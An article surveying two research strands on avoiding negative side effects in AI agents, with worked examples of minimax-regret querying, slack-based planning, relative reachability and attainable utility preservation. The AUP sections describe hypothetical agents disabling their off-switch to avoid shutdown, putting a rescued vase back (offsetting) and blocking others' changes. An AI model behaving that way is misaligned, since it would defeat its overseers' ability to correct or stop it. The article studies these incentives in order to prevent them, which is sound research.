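# How separate planning research and existential-risk research on AI side effects were, and why

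## The side-effect problem and the two groups that studied it

In artificial intelligence (AI), a side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that is not part of its stated task. For example, a robot might break a vase while carrying a box across a room. Many side effects are harmless, such as the robot draining its battery. Researchers use the term negative side effect (NSE) for one that the people concerned would not want.

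From about 2016, two groups of researchers looked for ways to build agents that avoid NSEs. One came from automated planning, an old branch of AI in which a program works out a course of action before it acts, and wrote mostly about household robots and self-driving cars. The other feared that a very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, which they regarded as a very large side effect. The two groups used much of the same mathematics, but the researchers worried about catastrophe seldom cited the planners.

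### The vase

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and four other researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed five research problems. An agent earns reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the agent will probably knock the vase over. Its designers can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the room also has electrical sockets to short out and walls to damage, and nobody can list every such thing beforehand. Amodei and colleagues argued more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" over the others.

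Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivery earns one point and each step reduces its value by one per cent. A straight route of six steps is then worth 0.99⁶, or about 0.941, and a detour of eight steps about 0.923. The straight route scores higher by less than 0.02, and the calculation does not include the vase. Better learning would not help, because an agent that maximised this objective perfectly would break the vase every time.

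Amodei and colleagues had two reasons for wanting a general way to avoid side effects, rather than leaving each designer to deal with vases and other hazards case by case. First, people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. Second, the same disturbances are bad under very different tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

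One remedy they sketched was an impact penalty, an amount that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world, *s′* is the baseline state against which the agent's impact is measured, *d* is the size of the deviation between *s* and *s′*, and β is the weight on that deviation. They pair the vase with an omelette. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the agent's task. In the sum above, a penalty of 0.1 for the vase makes the detour the better route, but an agent that earns a full point for an omelette would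 still make one despite the same penalty for the eggs. In *AI Safety*, a plain-language summary, Krakovna (2018) therefore defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the agent's objective.

How the agent behaves depends heavily on the baseline used to measure side effects. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including changes other people make. Amodei and colleagues called this version "very naive". Using the state the world would have reached had the agent done nothing largely fixes this problem. But doing nothing is hard to define, and it can be dangerous, for example when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

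### Decision processes, planning and learning

Both groups usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*. A discount factor below 1 makes later reward worth less; in the sum above it was 0.99. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward on average.

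A factored MDP describes each state with separate features, such as where the robot is, whether a door is open, and whether the carpet is clean. The designer can use these features to describe side effects, by asking which ones changed and which of those changes the user would mind. If a state is only an item in a long list, or a grid of pixels, the designer needs another way to measure change.

An agent can arrive at a policy through automated planning or reinforcement learning. Automated planning computes a course of action from a given model of what each action does. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without such a model, or does not rely on one, and learns how to act by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Classical, or symbolic, planning uses no probabilities or rewards. A state is a set of statements that are true, an action adds some statements and deletes others,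 and a goal is a set of statements that must hold at the end. The vase problem arises when the goal omits "the vase is intact", because a plan that deletes that statement is then as good a solution as one that keeps it.

### The planning strand

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) is the earliest of the main planning papers. All three researchers were then in computer science at the University of Michigan. Their example agent is a housekeeper whose user has warned it about a priceless vase but forgotten to mention that an open door lets the cat out. The agent has a complete model of the house but does not fully know which features the user would mind it changing. It therefore assumes that it may not change any feature the user hasn't mentioned, and asks about a few of them. It chooses the question that minimizes its worst-case loss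 relative to the best alternative question.

Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein of the University of Massachusetts and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research followed in 2020 with *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, in which the agent may give up a set amount of task performance to reduce harm. Their 2021 overview of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, collects cases from deployed machines. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it kept cleaning. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not move, because the cars had no information that edging forward would startle the birds. Saisubramanian and her colleagues use the seagull case to argue that a negative side effect can occur even when the agent has the right goal, since passengers do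 want the car to avoid running into things.

They are concerned with harms that are significant but not catastrophic, which they say happen more often and get overlooked. Discussion of negative side effects often focuses on catastrophes, they write, and these deserve attention, but designers generally test for them before deployment. Their example of a lesser harm is a car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which is bad enough to fix but hardly bad enough to take the car off the road.

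Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Queen's University in Canada, brought the problem into symbolic planning with *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). They thought researchers in that field had overlooked it. They count as a side effect any change that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, which is broader than Krakovna's definition and would include the broken eggs. Their main concern is how one agent's plan affects others. For example, a robot that finishes its task still holding the screwdriver prevents anyone else from using it.

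### The existential-risk strand

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) start from this risk in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Armstrong belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley; Levinstein was also at the Oxford institute. They observe that a very powerful AI with a goal such as "filter spam" could satisfy it by shutting down the whole internet. Because writing every safety condition into the goal becomes harder as the AI's power grows, they propose penalising the AI for making the world differ from one in which nobody had switched it on. Taylor and colleagues (2016) had already included a similar question among the eight topics in MIRI's research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*,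 asking what kinds of objective would keep a system from having an overly large impact.

At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the question into a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one small grid-shaped environment, the agent must push a box out of its way, and the shortest path leaves the box stuck in a corner. Victoria Krakovna, a member of that team, then led the work on relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they are from the baseline, and on a later method in Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The examples in her papers involve vases, boxes and sushi. She gave the larger motive in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), where she discussed the old thought experiment of an AI that turns the earth into paperclips and described the earth's conversion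 as a side effect of making them. Krakovna had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, she asked how well "(if at all)" such methods would work for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began by posting on an online forum as TurnTrout. In June 2018, *Worrying about the Vase* proposed giving the agent a list of permitted changes and penalising all others. By February 2019 he had a different method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises the agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) described the method, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner,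 Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled it up from toy grids. Turner later included the AUP paper in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), whose title reflects his motive. Researchers still build on AUP, most recently in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

Some people on each side were impatient with the other side's concerns. In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Ariel Conn (2016) recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Two years later, a commenter under Turner's forum post wanted to keep methods that help only with housecleaning robots out of the AI safety literature, fearing that the field would drift away from existential risk. One interviewer's impression and one comment are too little evidence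 to characterize two research communities. But the commenter's two examples of drift, housecleaning robots and self-driving cars, were the planners' main examples.

### Which papers go where

A paper's venue, stated motivation and funder together determine which strand it belongs to. Planning papers appear mainly at four conferences: AAAI and IJCAI, which cover all of AI, AAMAS for multi-agent systems and ICAPS for planning. Existential-risk papers tend to appear at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, as preprints, or on forums. When these criteria conflict, motivation matters most, though it may be stated in an interview or a forum post and not in the paper. Method doesn't distinguish the strands, because existential-risk research also used planners. Five of the seven agents that Turner and colleagues compared in their 2019 experiments were planners with perfect models of their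 environment.

The rule fits some cases badly. The Michigan group published at IJCAI and wrote about housekeeping, so its paper counts as planning research, but part of the group's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with existential risk, through the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Prasad Tadepalli is harder to place. He is an established researcher in machine learning and planning at Oregon State, the university that Saisubramanian had joined by 2021, and he co-wrote both of Turner's main papers on AUP. Those papers belong to the existential-risk strand because of Turner's motives and their funding, but putting Tadepalli himself there would be a guess.

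Motive doesn't clearly separate the two groups either. Klassen and colleagues mention catastrophic outcomes in their abstract and repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot that kills everyone between it and the coffee, while Amodei and colleagues set superintelligence aside as needlessly speculative for their purpose. Both strands took the vase example from Amodei and colleagues, whose paper is best treated as a common source.

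Research began slowly. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett found only four papers to survey from the first five years after Armstrong's original suggestions. People also read both groups' work from the start. In a seminar at Cambridge on 30 May 2018, *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) presented the Michigan paper and Armstrong and Levinstein's together. He judged the Michigan method reasonably efficient but narrow, and thought it probably required too much human feedback. He judged the other proposals harder to compute.

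| Date | Work | Strand | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, the vase example | common source | preprint |
| 2016 | Taylor and colleagues, research agenda | existential-risk | MIRI report |
| May 2017 | Armstrong and Levinstein, low impact (title page dated 2015) | existential-risk | preprint |
| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues, test environments | existential-risk | preprint |
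| June 2018 | Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability, first version | existential-risk | preprint; safety workshop at IJCAI 2019 |
| July 2018 | Zhang and colleagues, questions to the user | planning | IJCAI |
| February 2019 | Turner and colleagues, AUP | existential-risk | preprint; AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics, 2020 |
| June 2020 | Turner and colleagues, AUP in larger environments | existential-risk | preprint; NeurIPS 2020 |
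| 2020 | Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, multi-objective method | planning | IJCAI |
| August 2020 | Saisubramanian and colleagues, overview, first version | planning | preprint; AI Magazine, 2021 |
| December 2020 | Krakovna and colleagues, future tasks | existential-risk | NeurIPS |
| 2022 | Klassen and colleagues, symbolic planning | planning | AAAI |

### Six possible reasons for weak citation links

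A cross-citation is a citation from a paper in one strand to a paper in the other. At least six things could keep such citations rare, and each would leave different evidence.

1. Order in time. Nobody can cite a paper that does not exist yet. If this is the reason, the missing citations should fall on work that came out too late, planning papers should cite their predecessors in the other strand normally, and existential-risk papers written after 2020 should cite more planning work than those of 2019.

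2. Separate venues. Researchers read, review and hear about what their own conferences accept. Citations should then follow the conference more closely than the topic, and authors who attended the same workshops should cite each other across the divide.

3. Separate funding. Grants bring meetings, visits and shared students along with the money. A planning paper with a funder in common with the existential-risk strand should get noticed there, while similar papers on ordinary government grants go unread.

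4. Different vocabulary. Someone who searches for "impact measure" may never find a paper on "negative side effects". On this account authors should find the papers that use their own words and miss equally relevant ones that do not.

5. Different assumptions. One author may take for granted a list of features and a user who answers questions, and another may regard both as unavailable. Authors should then know the other strand's papers and set them aside for a stated reason, as Krakovna and colleagues did when they called the Michigan approach promising but not general, because it relies on state features.

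6. Methods too unlike to be useful. Even a reader who accepts the other side's assumptions may find nothing in its algorithms to borrow. Such citations as exist should then be brief mentions in surveys of related work, with no one running the other strand's method as a comparison. Nor should anyone have reinvented the other strand's ideas, and the separation would have cost little.

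## How four methods from the two groups handle the same task

A household robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a room and can take one of three routes. Crossing the carpet takes 4 units of time and leaves a permanent stain. Going past a box takes 6, because the robot must push the box aside. The long way round takes 9 and changes nothing. The user wants the switch off as soon as possible and has not mentioned the carpet or the box. Zhang and colleagues used a larger version of this room as their example; the times here are invented.

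A robot that only minimizes time will cross the carpet. Four methods, two from each strand, can lead it to choose another route, but they use different information and don't always lead to the same one.

### Asking the user one question

Zhang and colleagues sort the features of the world into free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features and must not change locked ones. It has no information about whether it may change unknown features, so it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. In this room the robot's position and the switch are free, and the carpet and the box are unknown.

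The best policy under that restriction is called safely-optimal. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, a standard way to maximize a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The program chooses numbers *x*(*s*, *a*), each of which is the expected discounted number of times that the robot takes action *a* in state *s*:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'} x(s',a') = \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, T(s' \mid s,a) + \delta(s',s_0) \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

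$$\text{and}\quad x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{wherever a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

The first constraint lets the robot act in a state only as often as it arrives there, and δ(*s′*, *s*₀) adds one arrival for the starting state. The second constraint rules out every state with a stained carpet or a moved box, which leaves only the long route. Unlike an impact penalty, this constraint has no weight, so no reward for speed could make the robot violate it.

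The long route is safe but may be needlessly slow, so the robot works out which unknown features are worth asking the user about. It first plans as if it could change anything and finds the carpet route, so the carpet is relevant. It then locks the carpet and plans again, which gives the box route, so the box is also relevant. With both locked, it finds the long route. It can skip the case with only the box locked, because the carpet route never touches the box. If there were another box in a corner, away from every good route, the robot would never ask about it. In Zhang and colleagues' larger room, with four relevant features, skipping cases this way removed 11 of the 16.

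Suppose the user will answer a question about one feature only. The cost of the robot's best safe route then depends on which question it asked and on what the user would allow:

| What the user would allow | Cost after asking about the carpet | Cost after asking about the box |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 9 | 9 |
| Staining the carpet only | 4 | 9 |
| Moving the box only | 9 | 6 |
| Both changes | 4 | 6 |

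Regret is what the robot loses by asking one question when another would have served it better. For a question *q* about *k* features, Zhang and colleagues define the maximum regret as

$$MR(q) = \max_{q'}\, \max_{C}\, \big[\, u(q', C) - u(q, C)\, \big]$$

where *q′* is any other question about *k* features, *C* is the set of features the user would really allow the robot to change, and *u* is the value of the safely-optimal policy once the user has answered. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is a user who would allow only the box to move. The robot then pays 9 when it could have paid 6, a regret of 3. If it asks about the box, the worst case is a user who doesn't mind the stain, and the regret is 9 − 4 = 5. The minimax-regret query is the one with the smaller maximum, so the robot asks about the carpet.

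This rule doesn't account for how likely each answer is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the user would allow the stain and a 50 per cent chance that they would let the robot move the box. Asking about the carpet then saves 0.5 units on average and asking about the box saves 1.5, but the rule still has the robot ask about the carpet. That is reasonable if the robot knows nothing about its user, but after a year in the house it could use what it has learned to choose the better question.

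Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 clean carpets in random places. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing a bare cell carried a random penalty of up to 1, so routes over the carpets usually scored better. The left column and the top row never had carpets, so there was always at least one safe path. Over 1,500 trials the algorithm always found a minimax-regret query, as an exhaustive search did, but much faster. An older greedy method was faster still but often chose worse questions, especially when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. In a three-carpet example from their talk, Zhang and colleagues showed that the greedy method's question could lead to a regret of 10, compared with 1 for the best question. The algorithm's advantage shrank when the robot could ask about nearly every carpet, since even random questions then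 did well.

These trials measured the quality of the questions in simulation, without people to answer them. Solving the linear program can also be impractical for a large MDP, and in the worst case the robot must solve it once for every subset of the relevant features. Zhang and colleagues point out that approximations are fairly harmless, because they affect which question the robot asks but not whether its final policy is safe. They also sketch a kind of question that lets the user allow a change as long as the robot reverses it before finishing. In the three-route room, the robot could ask whether it may move the box if it puts it back.

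### Allowing some slack on the task

A robot that has been working for weeks may have no information about the side effects of its actions, and so cannot ask about them. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) presents a method for this case. The robot keeps its original model of the task and learns a separate penalty for side effects from feedback. It then replans to minimize that penalty while keeping the cost of the task within a set amount, the slack (δ), of the lowest achievable cost. Saisubramanian's 2021 talk slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, give an example in which the lowest achievable cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so any policy costing between 10 and 15 is acceptable.

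The fullest account is in Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. Their experiments use a penalty of 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one. If the stain is severe and moving the box is mild, the three-route task works out as follows:

| Slack | Routes within the limit | Route chosen | Side-effect penalty |
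|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | carpet | carpet | 10 |
| 2 | carpet, box | box | 5 |
| 5 | carpet, box, long way | long way | 0 |

Saisubramanian and colleagues call this ordering lexicographic because it puts the task before side effects, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. An advantage is that nobody has to convert minutes of delay into the cost of cleaning a carpet. The disadvantage is that the robot can use up all its slack for even a tiny improvement. If moving the box carried a penalty of 0.01, a robot with a slack of 5 would still spend 3 more units of time to avoid it.

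The robot can also calculate how much slack it would need to avoid all side effects. It disables every action that causes one, plans again, and subtracts the original plan's cost from the new plan's. Here the slack is 9 − 4 = 5. If no route remains, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.

The formal rule in the 2022 paper is stricter than a limit on the whole route because it applies to each decision separately. In each state, the robot discards any action whose expected cost exceeds the best action's by more than (1 − γ)δ, where γ is the discount factor and δ is the slack. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95 and a slack of 5, that allowance is 0.25. Discounted allowances of 0.25 at every step add up to 5, so the total stays within the slack. But in this room the robot commits to a route at the first junction, where the box route costs 2 more than the carpet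 route and the long way costs 5 more. A robot that followed the rule literally would discard both and stain the carpet. The table above instead uses Saisubramanian and colleagues' verbal definition of slack, the largest acceptable loss on the task overall.

Much also depends on how the robot learns the penalties. The 2022 paper compares several sources of feedback:

- An ideal informant gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions.
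- A person approves or disapproves of individual actions, either strictly (objecting to every side effect) or leniently (objecting only to severe ones).
- A person watches the robot work and corrects it.
- A person demonstrates the task, and the robot treats every departure from the demonstration as harmful.
- The robot explores by itself, usually in a simulator that supplies the penalties.

Under strict approval, the robot in the three-route room gives every disapproved action the same fixed penalty, so it treats the stain and the moved box as equally bad. At a slack of 2 it has to cause at least one of them. The method breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot crosses the carpet. Under lenient approval, the robot avoids the carpet at a slack of 2, but at a slack of 5 it still moves the box because nobody has told it that moving the box matters.

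Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, pushing a box across a floor with some delicate surfaces and driving past puddles and pedestrians. Each task used five 15 × 15 grids, and results were averaged over 100 trials. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Exact penalties and strict approval cut side effects substantially after about 500 queries, while demonstrations sometimes failed to help even with more feedback. When they varied the slack from 40 to 100 per cent of the calculated minimum, side effects tended to fall as slack rose, and performance on the task worsened only slightly. Strict approval did worse in the version with unavoidable side effects, as it does in the three-route room at a slack of 2.

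Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a method adapted from Krakovna's group, which subtracts a weighted penalty from the task reward. It did poorly with side-effect penalties learned from exact answers to random queries. It did much better when the researchers supplied the true penalties, sometimes almost matching a perfectly informed agent. These results are weak evidence about relative reachability, because the researchers said a direct comparison was not feasible and replaced the original measure of deviation with their own learned one. The experiment mostly compared a weighted sum with a slack limit.

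The method also depends on what the robot can perceive. When the researchers removed the floor type from the robot's description of the world, it could no longer learn where pushing a box did damage. A robot that cannot tell carpet from floorboards would have the same trouble here, no matter how often the user objected.

Saisubramanian's talk included a survey on whether people would accept slower robots. She and her colleagues collected 183 valid responses about a robot vacuum cleaner and 183 about a self-driving car. Respondents were generally willing to accept a less efficient route in exchange for fewer mild side effects, and they were more willing to do so for the car. Because the machines were hypothetical, the responses only modestly support the idea that users would allow any particular amount of slack.

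The 2022 paper adds a second remedy, in which the user changes the room. For example, the user could roll up the carpet so that the robot can take the fastest route without staining anything. In the paper's formula, the value of a change is the reduction in the side-effect penalty minus the cost of making the change. If rolling up the carpet reduces the penalty by 10 and has a cost of 3, its value is 7. Changing the room helps even if the robot cannot learn. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the slack method to robots that cause harm only in combination.

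### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna's group wanted a penalty that would work without a list of important features or much human input. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the designer's reward function lacks the part that would specify which features of the environment to leave alone, and that a penalty on large changes is a coarse substitute for it.

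Relative reachability is one way to measure the size of a change. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(R(b; y) - R(x; y),\, 0\big)$$

Here *x* is the current state, *b* is the baseline, and the sum runs over all *N* states *y*. *R*(*x*; *y*) describes how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*. In the undiscounted version, it is the probability that the agent can ever reach *y*, and in the discounted version it also falls with the number of steps needed. The measure is therefore the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains in reachability don't offset losses.

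In the three-route room, leaving aside the robot's own position, there are four states: the carpet is clean or stained, and the box is in place or moved. All four are reachable at the start. Once the robot has stained the carpet, the two states with a clean carpet are gone for good, so *d* = 2/4 = 0.5. If the robot can push the box back, moving it puts nothing out of reach and *d* = 0. With an undiscounted penalty of weight β applied once, at the end of the task, the routes cost:

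- carpet: 4 + 0.5β
- box: 6
- long way: 9

The box route is therefore best whenever β is above 4. The robot never takes the long way, however large β is, because a reversible change carries no penalty. If the box instead jams permanently in a corner, it carries the same penalty as the stain, and the box route is always worse than crossing the carpet. The robot then stains the carpet when β is below 10 and takes the long way when β is above 10.

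Discounting changes these numbers a little. Suppose the robot needs one step to make or undo each reversible change, and each step multiplies reachability by 0.99. The stain then has a *d* of about 0.498 and the moved box about 0.005. The long way would now beat the box route, but only at a β of about 600.

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred. A simpler measure, unreachability, cannot do this because it depends only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline, so any irreversible change gets the maximum penalty. Relative reachability has a different weakness, which is that its penalty grows by less with each further loss. If every vase is an independent yes/no feature, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, the second another quarter, and the third another eighth. The tenth adds about a thousandth,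 so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to stop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

A starting-state baseline can also lead the agent to resist other people's changes, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. If a visitor in muddy boots were about to cross the carpet, the robot might block the door. Krakovna and colleagues test for interference in a small sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt, and it should leave the dish there.

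An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, removes that incentive but can create another. In a second test, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. Because the vase is broken in the inaction baseline, the rescued vase counts as a deviation, so the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward, a behavior called offsetting.

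The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is safe, so there is nothing to undo. Comparing only the two possible next states would miss delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. The agent therefore has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. This method can still fail to penalise damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing. Spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty because the crash would have spilt it anyway.

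They tested the combinations on small grids with an agent that learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, using 20 random seeds. The results for relative reachability, counting only losses, were:

| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | fails | passes | passes |
| Vase on a belt (offsetting) | passes | fails with discounting, passes without | passes |
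| Box and corner (irreversible damage) | passes | passes | passes |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so these two tests mainly check whether a penalty introduces new bad behaviour. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage that an ordinary agent would do. The agent scored 0 on that test without a penalty, and also with the unreachability measure.

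The results are also a best case. For every test, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who had such a measure could reward the agent for it directly. The exact method compares reachability between all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a small grid. A later method by Krakovna and colleagues instead rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks.

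### Keeping other goals within reach

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent could achieve, where relative reachability measures changes in where it could get to. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had. For each of them, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues compare this with the value of doing nothing, written ∅:

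$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\, \big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The division makes the penalty independent of the units the designer used for the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ plays the same role as β.

Suppose the robot's two auxiliary goals are to have a clean carpet and to deliver the box to the door. Each is worth 10 if the robot does nothing for now. Staining the carpet makes the first goal worthless, and pushing the box aside makes the second slightly harder. Ignoring small changes that come from the robot's own movement, the penalties are:

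| Action | Value of carpet goal | Value of box goal | Penalty | Penalty after division by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Step onto the carpet | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Push the box aside | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.05 |

At λ = 10, the carpet route totals 4 + 5 = 9, the box route 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 and the long way 9, so the robot moves the box. It would cross the carpet if λ were below about 4.4 and take the long way if λ were above 60. If neither auxiliary goal involved the carpet, the robot would stain it at any λ.

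The penalty uses absolute values, so pushing the box closer to the door would also count against the robot, even though it makes the second goal easier. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a penalty only on losses would not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be switched off will be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost every goal.

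Here too the agent needs to look ahead. Suppose it has two steps to disable its off-switch, and its one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. Disabling the switch now, rather than waiting a single step, changes the value of that goal by only 1, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing until shutdown, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the discount factor γ = 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

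"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tested AUP on five small grids and removed the method's design features one at a time. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner (Options), bumping into a person (Damage), disabling its off-switch (Correction), putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt (Offset), and stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
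|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

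Turner and colleagues tested the 2018 version of relative reachability, which failed two tests because it used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses. They expected a version with a stepwise baseline and absolute differences to pass all five. The table is therefore better evidence for those two changes than for measuring goals instead of states.

The exact set of auxiliary goals matters fairly little. Turner and colleagues used 30 random reward functions by default, but five were enough in the crate test. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things, so that an action that ruins one often ruins others, including the one the designer had in mind. When the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and left it unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The researchers suggest starting with a high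 λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which would not require knowing the side effects in advance.

In 2020 Turner and colleagues moved their experiments to SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier grids. The agent is rewarded for building or removing patterns of cells, but its reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from those that would have been there without the agent.

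Random reward functions over so many states would have taken far too long to learn. Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, using 100,000 steps of random play, and treated that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared AUP with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with no side-effect penalty:

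| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

This is the strongest experimental result for any of the four methods, because the environments were large and partly random and nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but it is uneven. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28 per cent as many, and its results varied noticeably with the levels the game generated. A crude penalty for every change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but it also earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world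 changed by itself, this penalty usually left the agent with no reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. They were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results than using one.

They also proved a result that helps explain why AUP tolerates moving a box but not staining a carpet. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most *k* steps each way, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 can differ between the two states by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With *k* = 2 and the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this limit is about 2, out of a possible 33. The limit doesn't apply to the carpet because the agent can't remove the stain.

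### What each method needs

| Method | Model of the environment | Named features | A person to consult | A "do nothing" action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-regret query | complete | yes | answers a question | no |
| Slack | complete for the task | yes, including ones that predict harm | gives feedback, unless a simulator supplies penalties | no |
| Relative reachability | to simulate doing nothing | no | no | yes, except with the starting-state baseline |
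| AUP | only for delayed effects | no | no | yes |

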